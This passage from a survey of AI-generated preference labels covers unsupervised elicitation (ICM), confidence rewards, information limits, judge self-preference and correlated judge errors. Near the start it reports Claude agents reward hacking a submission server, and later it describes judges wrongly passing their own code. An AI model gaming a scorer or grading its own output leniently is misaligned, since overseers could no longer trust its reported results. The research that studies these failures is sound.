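Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a recent attempt to raise this figure on chat data, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model teaching a 4-billion-parameter one. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap. Claude agents then worked on it for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

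The agents could submit predictions to a server and see their score as often as they liked. Anthropic says in its technical report that this made reward hacking worse, and that only a very strict limit on submissions suppressed it. A domain without labels has no such server to score predictions. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reports that the results disappeared in production. For reward models, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) warns that a student's gains on familiar preferences can disappear when the preferences change.

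Easy-to-hard generalisation trains a model on good labels for questions that people can answer, in the hope that it will apply the same standard to questions they can't. For example, a model might learn from statements about which of two numbers is larger and then judge solutions to word problems. This requires that the same standard apply to both the easy and the hard questions. A model that has learned to spot arithmetic slips may still miss a false assumption in a long proof.

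### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that uses no human labels. ICM starts with a few thousand claims such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". It searches for the set of "true" and "false" labels that is most coherent according to a pretrained model, then trains the model on those labels.

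Coherence has two parts. The first is mutual predictability. The method hides one label, shows the model the other claims with their labels, and records how probable the model finds the hidden label. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms:

P = sum over all claims of log p( label | claim, all the other labelled claims )

The second part, I, counts contradictions. "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true, and neither can two different answers to the same maths problem. The total score is

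U = αP − I

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are 16 ways to label them. The table shows scores for four, using invented probabilities and an α of 50, the researchers' starting value. The quantity I counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

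| Labels for statements 1–4 | Probability of each label given the others | P | I | U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 | −322 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The first row is the correct labelling. If honesty is labelled more harmless than lying, the model assigns a higher probability to correct code being more harmless than hacked tests, so each label makes the others more likely. The second row is also consistent, but it uses "harmless" to mean "harmful", which the model rates as less likely. The third row mixes the two readings.

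Calling everything true makes each label very easy to predict, and in this example it gets the best score despite its contradictions. Wen and colleagues ran into a similar problem, since maximising U alone left many contradictions in the labels. Their search therefore removes contradictions directly:

1. Give random labels to eight claims and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, favouring those with a logical link to a labelled one. The search may also return to a claim it has already labelled, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
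3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable in light of the current labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the two claims and keep the one with the highest U.
5. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−d/T).

The number T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on. A change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. Accepting some bad changes early makes it easier to escape a poor start. Even when the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

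*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why coherent labels should tend to be correct. A labelling to which the pretrained model assigns high probability has a short description in terms of what the model has already learned, and favouring short descriptions is a standard way to avoid fitting noise. The argument depends on the pretrained model being a good summary of the world, because a misconception found throughout its training text would also be coherent.

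### Results against human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3.1 models on four tasks. In two of them, the models judged whether answers were correct, for school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The third used Alpaca, a collection of requests with two answers each. In the fourth, the models had to say which of two blog posts a man had written. The table shows accuracy after learning from each source of labels, along with the best result from a CCS probe.

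| Task | CCS probe | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | Labels from the dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Author's gender | | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The dataset's labels are the correct answers for every task except Alpaca, where each training pair is labelled with a single annotator's opinion. ICM's lead on Alpaca is about 23 of the 933 test pairs. The test labels were the majority view of four people, so the result shows that ICM came closer to a group's opinion than training on individual opinions did, but not that ICM is correct on pairs most people misjudge.

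The gender task comes closer to that, because the bloggers had stated their gender and people are bad at guessing it. Five annotators got 60% of the test pairs right, against about 80% for ICM. The researchers chose the task to test whether a model has knowledge that people can't provide as labels, not because the prediction is useful.

They also checked whether the model tolerated wrong labels in general. When they gave it labels with as many errors as ICM's, but in random places, it did substantially worse. ICM's mistakes probably do less damage because they fit the model's own concept of the task. That also makes them hard to find by looking for labels that seem out of place.

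### An assistant trained on 5,000 unlabelled pairs

Wen and colleagues then tried ICM on the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The model labelled 5,000 pairs of answers according to which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". Long conversations don't fit together in one prompt, so the researchers modified ICM to split the data into parts, train the model on all but one part, and have it relabel the remaining part. They used the labels to train a reward model, and used that to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, using the human labels that Anthropic uses in production.

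The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code, perhaps because the human labels are especially good where answers are clearly right or wrong.

All of these scores came from Anthropic's production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, which presumably learned partly from human preferences. The evaluation therefore probably reintroduced human judgements. A developer in a domain without curated data would have no such reward model. The scores also measure agreement with a model closely related to the one that wrote the labels. If Opus and Sonnet both favour a certain tone, the assistant trained on Sonnet's labels would score higher for using it, and only a comparison by people could show whether they like that tone too.

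On RewardBench, however, which tests the reward models themselves, the Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained with ICM. On two difficult parts of the test it reached 66%, where most of the other reward models were close to chance. Either this extra accuracy made little difference to the assistants, or the Opus reward model couldn't detect the difference it made.

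ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat training on 512 human labels by 6% for Sonnet and by 15.2% for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Much the same comparison applies to a project that can afford only a few hundred labels, provided the model has already learned the project's standard.

### Poems about the sun

The researchers designed one test to make ICM fail. They imagined someone who likes poems that mention the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word. They asked Llama 70B which poem was better, with no mention of the sun in the instructions. ICM's accuracy was no better than chance.

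Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can only elicit salient concepts, meaning those that already stand out to the model. Llama has some idea of what makes a poem good, but the sun is not part of it. Nothing inside the search would have revealed the failure, because ICM would still have found labels that predicted one another well, but for a different preference.

A community that wants advice on family disputes could face the same problem. Its members may prefer answers that defer to an older relative, while the model's most coherent idea of good advice favours frankness. Writing the preference down would help, although the community would still have to agree on the principles. Wen and colleagues suggest combining ICM with a constitution. People would write each principle, ICM would label which answer follows it better, and people would check that the model has understood it.

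### How much the search adds

In January 2026 another group, including one of the original researchers, tested which parts of ICM mattered (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*). They first put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. On the main tasks, this alone closed 53–93% of the gap between asking the model directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. Even from a wrongly labelled example, the model can learn what kind of question to expect and how to answer.

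They then used the model's predictions as examples for the next round and removed contradictions each time. This closed 83–100% of the gap. It also labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, while ICM took hours on four large processors to label 256. The models evidently needed little help to do these tasks, so success on them is weak evidence that a method could extract knowledge that is harder to reach.

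Some of the original results therefore look less secure. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the code had finished the batch. A developer without correct labels to check against couldn't have known when to stop. Other researchers told the team of similar problems.

On TruthfulQA, the rule for contradictions leaked information about the correct labels. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the candidate answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The rule forces answers with the same correct label to receive the same label, so a model that correctly labels London as wrong also labels Rome and Moscow correctly. On the gender task, Llama scored about 75% without examples in the new tests, compared with about 65% in the original ones,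 so ICM can account for much less of the final accuracy.

More training data widened the gap between the simple unsupervised methods and training on correct labels. When the training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy with correct labels rose by around 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues explain that a model learns something new from a large set of correct labels, while training on its own labels only brings out what it already had. They didn't run ICM at this size, but their explanation would also apply to it.

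### Moral judgements

ICM suits moral questions because people disagree about the labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied it to four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 everyday judgements from the Commonsense Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. Training on them worked about as well as training on human labels.

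The results on ETHICS, a set of short moral scenarios, depended on the kind of reasoning involved. The table shows accuracy before and after ICM.

| Model | Common sense | Utilitarian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% → 86% | 52% → 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% → 96% | 49% → 60% |

One common-sense question is whether it was clearly wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat. The utilitarian questions ask which of two events is more pleasant, such as a game that makes a little brother giggle or one that tires him out for a nap. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the difficulty of weighing consequences. Another reason may be that a single rule seldom connects one pair of events to the next, which would make mutual predictability less informative.

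ICM recovered the moral views that most annotators shared. The scenarios written for the ETHICS dataset came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and its makers discarded the ambiguous ones. Good results on the remaining scenarios don't show how ICM would label questions disputed within a community or between communities.

Another test used 8,094 statements about human rights, each naming a group of people. Pretrained models got about 12% of them wrong, their chat versions about 10% and ICM 4.1%. The improvement was smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. This test suits ICM unusually well because giving the same answer for every group scores well, and labels that follow one pattern are easy to predict from each other.

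Alizadeh and colleagues also trained a reward model without human labels. ICM labelled 4,000 examples, and a first reward model trained on those labelled the rest of the set of about 199,000. The final reward model was 71.3–75.4% accurate, slightly below one that started from human labels. Yet the policy trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons against the policy trained with the human-supervised model. A less accurate reward model would not normally produce a much better policy, so the policy may have won for reasons other than closer agreement with the moral labels.

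### Three harder tests

All these datasets are convenient in ways that a new domain may not be. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder ones in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested several methods, including CCS and an easy-to-hard probe trained on comparisons of numbers, but replaced ICM with repeated prompting, which takes less compute.

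**Irrelevant features that stand out.** Each maths question came with a correct and an incorrect solution. In one version, the prompt also said a professor had reached one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. Most lost less than 5 points from extra exclamation marks and question marks, and less than 2 from a change of tense.

Clear instructions didn't solve the problem. When the researchers asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When they asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. For a domain with its own standard, this is more worrying than the poem test, because the labels tracked the wrong concept even though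 the prompt named the right one.

In many safety tasks, nearly all the available examples are harmless. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware, and measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, every method scored 0.75 or less except the easy-to-hard probe, which scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. That probe was trained only on labelled statements about numbers, not on the unbalanced data. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it scored only 0.67.

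Imbalance wasn't always harmful. Some probes performed as well as before, or better, at assessing maths solutions after training only on incorrect ones, but clearly worse after training only on correct ones. The first result surprised the researchers and makes it hard to predict which unbalanced datasets will reduce performance.

**Questions without a correct answer.** The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions, for example on how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the maths and undecided about the politics. The researchers measured this as

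relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores / variance of all the scores

with equal weight on the two subjects. The result is 50% if the scores for both are spread in the same way, and it approaches 100% if the political scores stay close to the middle. None of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached 60%, even though some ranked correct maths solutions well. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the researchers' own summary on Anthropic's blog, adds that repeated prompting ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

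A reward model trained on such labels would score one side's opinions as if they were correct answers to arithmetic problems, and the contradiction check would not detect the error. Combining several probes, or adding easy labelled examples to CCS, sometimes helped but never reliably. Canavan and colleagues could measure these effects only because they had the correct labels. They warn that in practice a method might fail unnoticed until the consequences became obvious.

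### Rewarding confidence

Other methods skip the labels and reward the policy directly for its confidence. The simplest is a majority vote, which relies on the same assumption as rubrics from pooled answers. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a model that writes its own questions. The only human input is a prompt that names a topic, such as algebra word problems. One copy of the model writes a problem and another answers it several times. Answers that match the majority get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The copy that writes problems gets 1 if some but not all of the answers agree, which steers it towards problems of moderate difficulty.

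A model with 3 billion parameters improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. Rewarding it only for the format of its answers raised the equation score to 55.3%, so most of the gain on equations may not have come from the vote. The same control raised the multiplication score to only 82.6%.

Like verifiable rewards, voting requires answers that a program can compare. *DE-Venus* (2026) describes rewards that work on any text because they use the probabilities of the model's next words. One of the common measures is entropy:

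H = − sum over possible words of p × log p

If the model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy H is 0.33 nats, and if it gives each word 0.5, H is 0.69. A reward for low entropy therefore favours answers in which the model puts most of the probability on one or a few words at each step.

Confidence is useful because models are more often right when they are sure, but the reward also reinforces answers that are confident and wrong. Suppose a model answers the asbestos question with six years 60% of the time and with the correct three years 40% of the time. In a vote among 15 answers, six years wins about 79% of the time. Training then makes that answer more common, and once the model gives it 70% of the time, it wins 95% of the votes. If the model had initially favoured three years, the same process would have made it reliably correct.

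*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) observed this spiral during training. A model trained on its own majority votes improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. The accuracy of the votes had been falling steadily before the collapse. Excluding the wrong votes kept training stable, which suggests that they were the main cause, but identifying them requires the correct answers.

The policy can also raise its measured confidence in ways that have little to do with the question. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared five such rewards on a small Qwen model and found that training on this kind of reward eventually collapsed whatever the settings. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers very short, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy encouraged repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.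 *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) reports that confidence rewards push models towards common, formulaic text in creative writing.

### Confidence in medicine and law

Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GEM*, try to reward a more careful kind of confidence. They had medicine and law in mind. For each question the model writes up to five answers with step-by-step reasoning, and each gets the score

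S = −(entropy at the final answer) + λ × (average entropy at the most uncertain steps)

The first term rewards a firm conclusion, and the second, weighted by λ, rewards considering alternatives along the way. Training then favours answers that score above average.

GEM still uses human judgements, since it starts from 3,000 labelled pairs. In the medical test, its choice matched the preferred answer in 78.2% of 500 pairs, against about 72% for the best rival method, a difference of about 30 pairs. Without the scoring and the new training step, agreement was 70.5%. Zhao and colleagues describe these results as agreement with medical experts, but they say the labels came from "experts or heuristic signals", so it's unclear how many came from doctors.

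The experiments don't include law. The asbestos question suggests what could go wrong there. The entropies below are invented, and λ is 0.5.

| Reasoning and answer | Entropy at uncertain steps | Entropy at final answer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighs contract and injury law, firmly says three years | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Weighs contract and injury law, firmly says six years | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
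| Says three years at once | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Weighs both, leans towards three years but stays unsure | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The average score is about 0.18, so training would make the well-argued wrong answer more likely. It would also discourage both the response that identified the limit immediately and the one that hesitated with good reason.

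## Whether generated preferences end the dependence on people

A solicitor can correct a model that gets the time limit for an asbestos claim wrong, because the right limit is in the Limitation Act 1980 even if nobody has turned it into preference data. Other standards aren't in any statute, textbook or forum post, so only the people who hold them could correct a model that gets them wrong.

### The argument from information

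The case that generated preferences cannot replace people has three premises:

1. In a new domain, a correct label carries information about what the people concerned want or need.
2. A generator has only its pretraining text, its later training, its instructions and any feedback from the world.
3. What cannot be recovered from these sources cannot be recovered by generating more labels.

The last premise has a formal version in information theory, the data-processing inequality, which Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply to synthetic data. Let X be the standard that people in the domain hold, D the data a model learned from, and Z the trained model. If everything the model knows about X came through D, then

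I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds because the model is computed from the data, so the data and the model together contain no more information about X than the data alone, and the model by itself cannot contain more than the two together. When a model trains on its own labels, the inequality applies again in every round, with the old model in place of D and the new one in place of Z. Random sampling makes the answers more varied, but it adds no information about which of them are right.

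Suppose a son in a small community has quarrelled with his father over land and asks a model what to do. One possible answer is that he should speak to his father, and another is that he should ask an aunt to speak first. Similar communities are evenly split between the two customs, and nothing in the model's training indicates which one this community follows. A million generated labels would provide none of the one bit of missing information, and would have a 50% chance of favouring the wrong custom. A single member of the community who reports the custom correctly 90% of the time would provide 0.53 bits.

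### Objections to the premises

A label may carry less information than the argument requires, because it may only draw out what the model learned in pretraining. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that strong reasoning is latent in pretrained models and that very few examples can bring it out. If the same is true of values, thousands of labels are unnecessary.

Some human answers are still needed to select the right standard. Suppose the model has learned 1,000 possible standards for family advice, one of which is the community's. Identifying that one takes about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000). With well-chosen questions, ten perfectly reliable answers could be enough, but if each answer provides only 0.53 bits, at least 19 are needed. No answers are needed only if the model would have chosen the right standard without them, which it did not do for the reader who liked poems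 about the sun.

Another objection is that feedback from the world has no fixed limit, because tests and experiments keep adding new information. Li, Sun and Deng include this by adding an outside signal, S, to the inequality:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

The extra term is the information about X that the signal adds to what the data already provided. Proof checkers and compilers supply such signals, which explains how models can improve at mathematics and code by training on their own work. The objection succeeds wherever an instrument or a program can measure what matters. A clinical trial can measure how much a drug lowers blood pressure, but somebody has to ask patients whether they would accept its side effects.

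The signal also has to stay fixed while the model changes. Li, Sun and Deng describe a judge model that had to infer unstated criteria from a conversation and check answers against them. They trained it repeatedly on its own earlier judgements. The answers stayed the same, but it accepted fewer each round and eventually rejected nearly all. They give no figures for this result, which comes from unfinished work.

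In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object to using the inequality as a guide to what models can learn, because it does not account for how much computation learning requires. The rules of a game determine its best strategies, so a program that works out those strategies from the rules gains no information in the formal sense. Yet AlphaZero, which learned from the rules without any human games, became better than any human player. For a learner with limited computing power, working out the consequences of the rules produces knowledge it could not otherwise use.

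This is a good reason to expect generated data to help wherever the standard is known and its consequences are hard to work out. AlphaZero had such a standard because the rules of a game define winning, but the son's question has no equivalent. Finzi and colleagues also say that their measure of learnable structure does not show whether the structure is relevant to a particular task.

General values might fill the gap. A model that has learned why people object to hidden fees can probably recognise a hidden fee in a type of contract that nobody has labelled. In that case, the standard could be recovered from the model's training, so the premise still holds and the domain lacked only labels. The approach works less well when general values conflict. Respect for parents and openness within a family are both widely shared values, and the community's custom is a way of reconciling them. A model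 could know both values and still choose the wrong answer for the son.

### Unlabelled and unrecorded standards

The objections are strongest for domains that merely lack labels, and weakest for those whose standard nobody has recorded.

| Where the standard is | Example | What generated labels can do | What people still supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In a published rule | Time limits for injury claims | Apply the rule to new cases | A check that the model has the current rule |
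| In a program | A formal proof | Rank any number of attempts | The statement to prove |
| Implied by existing text | A polite business letter | Bring out the model's idea of politeness | Enough answers to confirm the idea is right |
| Recorded nowhere | Who should raise a quarrel over land | Repeat the model's guess | The standard itself |

A single domain can contain all four kinds. Suppose the community might ask about 100 types of family dispute, and its members agree with ordinary published advice on 70 of them. On another 20, they follow customs that appear in novels or in books about the region, which a model could apply if prompted well. The remaining 10 depend on customs that nobody has written down.

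If the model gets the first 90 right and applies ordinary advice to the rest, its labels could be 90% accurate and still be wrong on every unrecorded custom. Its confidence may be just as high in those cases, because it treats them as ordinary disputes. Sorting the disputes into the three groups therefore requires someone from the community. Some disputes may also be so new that members have not yet formed a view, so no record could contain the answer.

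### Human choices in unlabelled data

Even a method that uses no preference labels learns from people's choices. Lao (2026), in *Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning*, argues this for computer vision, where researchers often call a method "unsupervised" if its images have no labels. But people chose what to photograph and which pictures to keep. A web search for tigers mostly returns centred animals in standard poses, and one for cups often returns cups with the handle on the right. DINO, a widely used family of image models, did worse on a standard test when its developers added more generic pictures that were not centred on an object.

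Developers also choose which differences a model should ignore. Training an image model to treat a picture and its mirror image as the same works for most objects but fails for road signs, where the direction of an arrow matters.

Much of this carries over to language. A model that labels its own answers has learned what "helpful" means from text that people wrote and other people selected. Its developer also chooses the prompts and the word "helpful". The equivalent of the mirrored road sign would be treating two Hindi sentences as the same when they differ only in the word for "you", and so losing the difference in respect. Lao's measurements don't carry over, because they concern images and papers about images. He also points out that some structure in visual data comes from geometry and motion, not from people. Text has fewer such sources, so the argument is probably stronger for language.

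The claim that every method depends on people in this sense is broad, but it can still be useful if it leads researchers to disclose how. Lao accepts that no system can learn without assumptions and says this is a reason to disclose them, including the sources of data, the filtering rules and any pretrained model. For generated preferences, a similar list would include the people who wrote the prompts, criteria and reference answers, and those whose preferences shaped the judge. It would also have to include the human labels that the RLAIF researchers used to choose their instructions. Such a list would show whether the people behind the data were the people the model was meant to serve.

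### When the generator and the judge are related

Developers who cannot have people check the results often use another model instead. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) warns that if one model family supplies the answers, the target and the judgement, a rising score may reflect only growing agreement within the family.

In *Preference Leakage* (2025), a different Li and Sun and their colleagues measured one form of this problem, in which a judge overrates a model because that model learned from data written by the judge or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained copies of the pretrained models Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B to imitate each set of answers. The judges compared the resulting "student" models on two sets of test questions.

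The preference leakage score compares the win rates that two judges give the same student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this excess over the two students, each rated by its own teacher. The table shows the scores for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini under three kinds of relationship.

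| Relationship between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance: the generator had learned from the judge's answers, and reused the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, with different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

Using a related model as the judge therefore helps much less than it seems to if one model learned from the other. The bias grew with the share of synthetic data in the training mixture, with no clear level below which it disappeared. It was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on subjective ones such as writing, where developers are also least likely to have a verifiable reward.

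The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small text classifier correctly identified which of the three teachers had taught a student 82.4% of the time. Style and format seem to be part of the cause. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, the leakage score for Qwen or Mistral students of GPT and Gemini models fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

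Leakage was much smaller, at 5.2%, when the generator only labelled pairs for DPO instead of writing answers to imitate. This is reassuring for methods that use a model only as a judge. The pair of GPT-4o and Llama also showed almost no leakage (−0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for Qwen). However, the score measures only how far two judges disagree, so it would also be near zero if both overrated the same answers.

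### Judges that favour their own answers

In a self-rewarding loop, the judge grades its own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether precise criteria prevent judges from favoring their own answers. The study used coding problems and simple instructions such as "no commas", which a program can check, and counted how often judges passed an answer that had failed. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from unrelated models. Most judges showed a much smaller bias on code, and on the simple instructions the bias was statistically clear for only two of the twelve judges.

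On HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more susceptible to it than those about accuracy. Two Llama judges graded their own answers more harshly than other models'. A committee of five judges reduced the bias on the simple instructions without removing it.

Models that seem to favour their own answers are probably, in some cases, just unable to tell that those answers are wrong. A model tends to give wrong answers to questions it finds difficult, and it may also struggle to judge other answers to those questions. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced each judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge was just as likely to choose the replacement, it was not favouring itself. Across reproductions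 of four earlier studies, this difficulty in judging hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers.

GPT-5's figure may partly reflect the same problem, since its failures are presumably on the hardest coding tasks. However, Pombal and colleagues report that some self-preference remains after they control for difficulty. Roytburg's group also found that some remained. For Qwen 2.5 32B on general requests, the measured bias fell from 22.3% to 11.9%.

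When a model generates preference labels, its ignorance of which answer is better is as much a problem for the developer as favouritism towards its own answers. Either way, the labels are least reliable on the questions the model answers poorly, which are the questions where labels from another source are most needed.

### Why more judges may not help

Adding judges works well if their mistakes are independent. Five judges who are each right 70% of the time reach about 84% by majority vote. If all five make identical mistakes, the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

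Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real models fall between these extremes. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. A standard formula converts the correlation between judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent votes:

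effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

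The best single judge matched the panel on this test and beat it on two similar ones and on RewardBench. But a developer needs correct labels to know which judge is best. People also share mistakes, though apparently fewer than the judges do. Simulated groups of ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three sentence tests.

Better models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared groups of judges on the same 400 preference pairs from RewardBench. The frontier group in the second row is GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

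| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 frontier models | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The same 3 and 3 Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mixing them with weaker models made the errors more independent but lowered the accuracy of the vote on these pairs. On 300 safety pairs, where the frontier models had less of an advantage, the mixed group was the most accurate, at 71.3%. Effective votes measure how much independent evidence a panel supplies, so they don't directly predict its accuracy.

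Many developers keep only the pairs on which most judges agree, which removes disagreements but keeps the mistakes that judges share. Hossain and colleagues tested this by reversing the reference labels on up to 20% of 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, choosing pairs where judges prone to position bias already supported the other answer. The accuracy of the retained majority decisions fell to 79%, but the correlation between the judges' votes also fell, and the panel's apparent number of independent votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. A developer who looked only at the votes would have thought the panel had improved. Choosing a better way to combine the votes required about 100 trusted labels.

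### Loss of diversity over repeated rounds

A self-rewarding model can strengthen its own bias with each round and can eventually stop producing the alternatives. Suppose that 70% of a model's answers about family disputes recommend frankness and 30% recommend going through a relative. The model then judges random pairs of its answers and picks the frank one in 60% of mixed pairs. If it learns to reproduce the chosen answers, the share recommending a relative falls to about 26% after one round and 5% after ten. Once that share reaches zero, even a judge who knows the community's custom cannot select such an answer.

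Li, Sun and Deng describe the same pattern in research on self-training. Models produce too few rare examples when they generate their own training data, and the loss is greatest when synthetic data gradually replaces real data. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, models collapse when synthetic data replaces the original data but consistently avoid collapse when it is added to the original data. Those findings concern the general quality and variety of text, so they don't guarantee that a minority's preferred answer will survive selection by a biased judge.

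Taking answers from several models may restore less variety than a developer expects. Kohli cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, within and across model families. Keeping human-written answers in the training data would be safer, but a domain without curated data has few of them.

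## Using a small number of human judgements

A project that can't afford tens of thousands of human judgements can often afford a few hundred. A developer can use these labels in three ways:

- **Steering:** the labels train a model, or serve as examples for labelling much more data.
- **Correcting:** people and a judge model label the same few pairs, and the difference between them shows how far to adjust the judge's results on a larger set.
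- **Checking:** labels kept out of training measure how well the finished model does.

Human judgements are best for steering a model when they cover the pairs it can learn most from, such as those it gets wrong. Judgements used for correcting or checking need to come from a random sample of the cases the model will be used on. Judgements already used to steer a model can't be reused to check it fairly.

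Meta-learning can steer a model using 100 pairs, and specialists can also use their time to write rubrics. Other methods use human labels to guide the labelling of a much larger collection.

### Forty million pairs and fewer than 20 annotators

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs, named SynPref-40M, from more than 40 public sources. They kept 26 million to train a series of reward models for the company Skywork AI. The existing labels were of mixed quality. A reward model trained on all the popular public datasets together averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 averaged by a model trained on the best single dataset.

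The first stage of sorting covered about a million pairs in eight rounds:

1. Language models wrote notes on each pair, including how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want, and how to judge the two responses.
2. Annotators labelled some of the pairs with the help of these notes, search engines and language models. They had to make the final judgement themselves.
3. A reward model learned from pairs that language models had labelled, and the researchers tested it on the human labels.
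4. A search found unlabelled pairs similar to those the reward model had judged badly. Each mistake brought in up to eight new pairs. A correct choice brought in up to 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability the reward model gave to that choice. A choice made with a probability of 0.6 therefore brought in four, and one with 0.95 brought in one.
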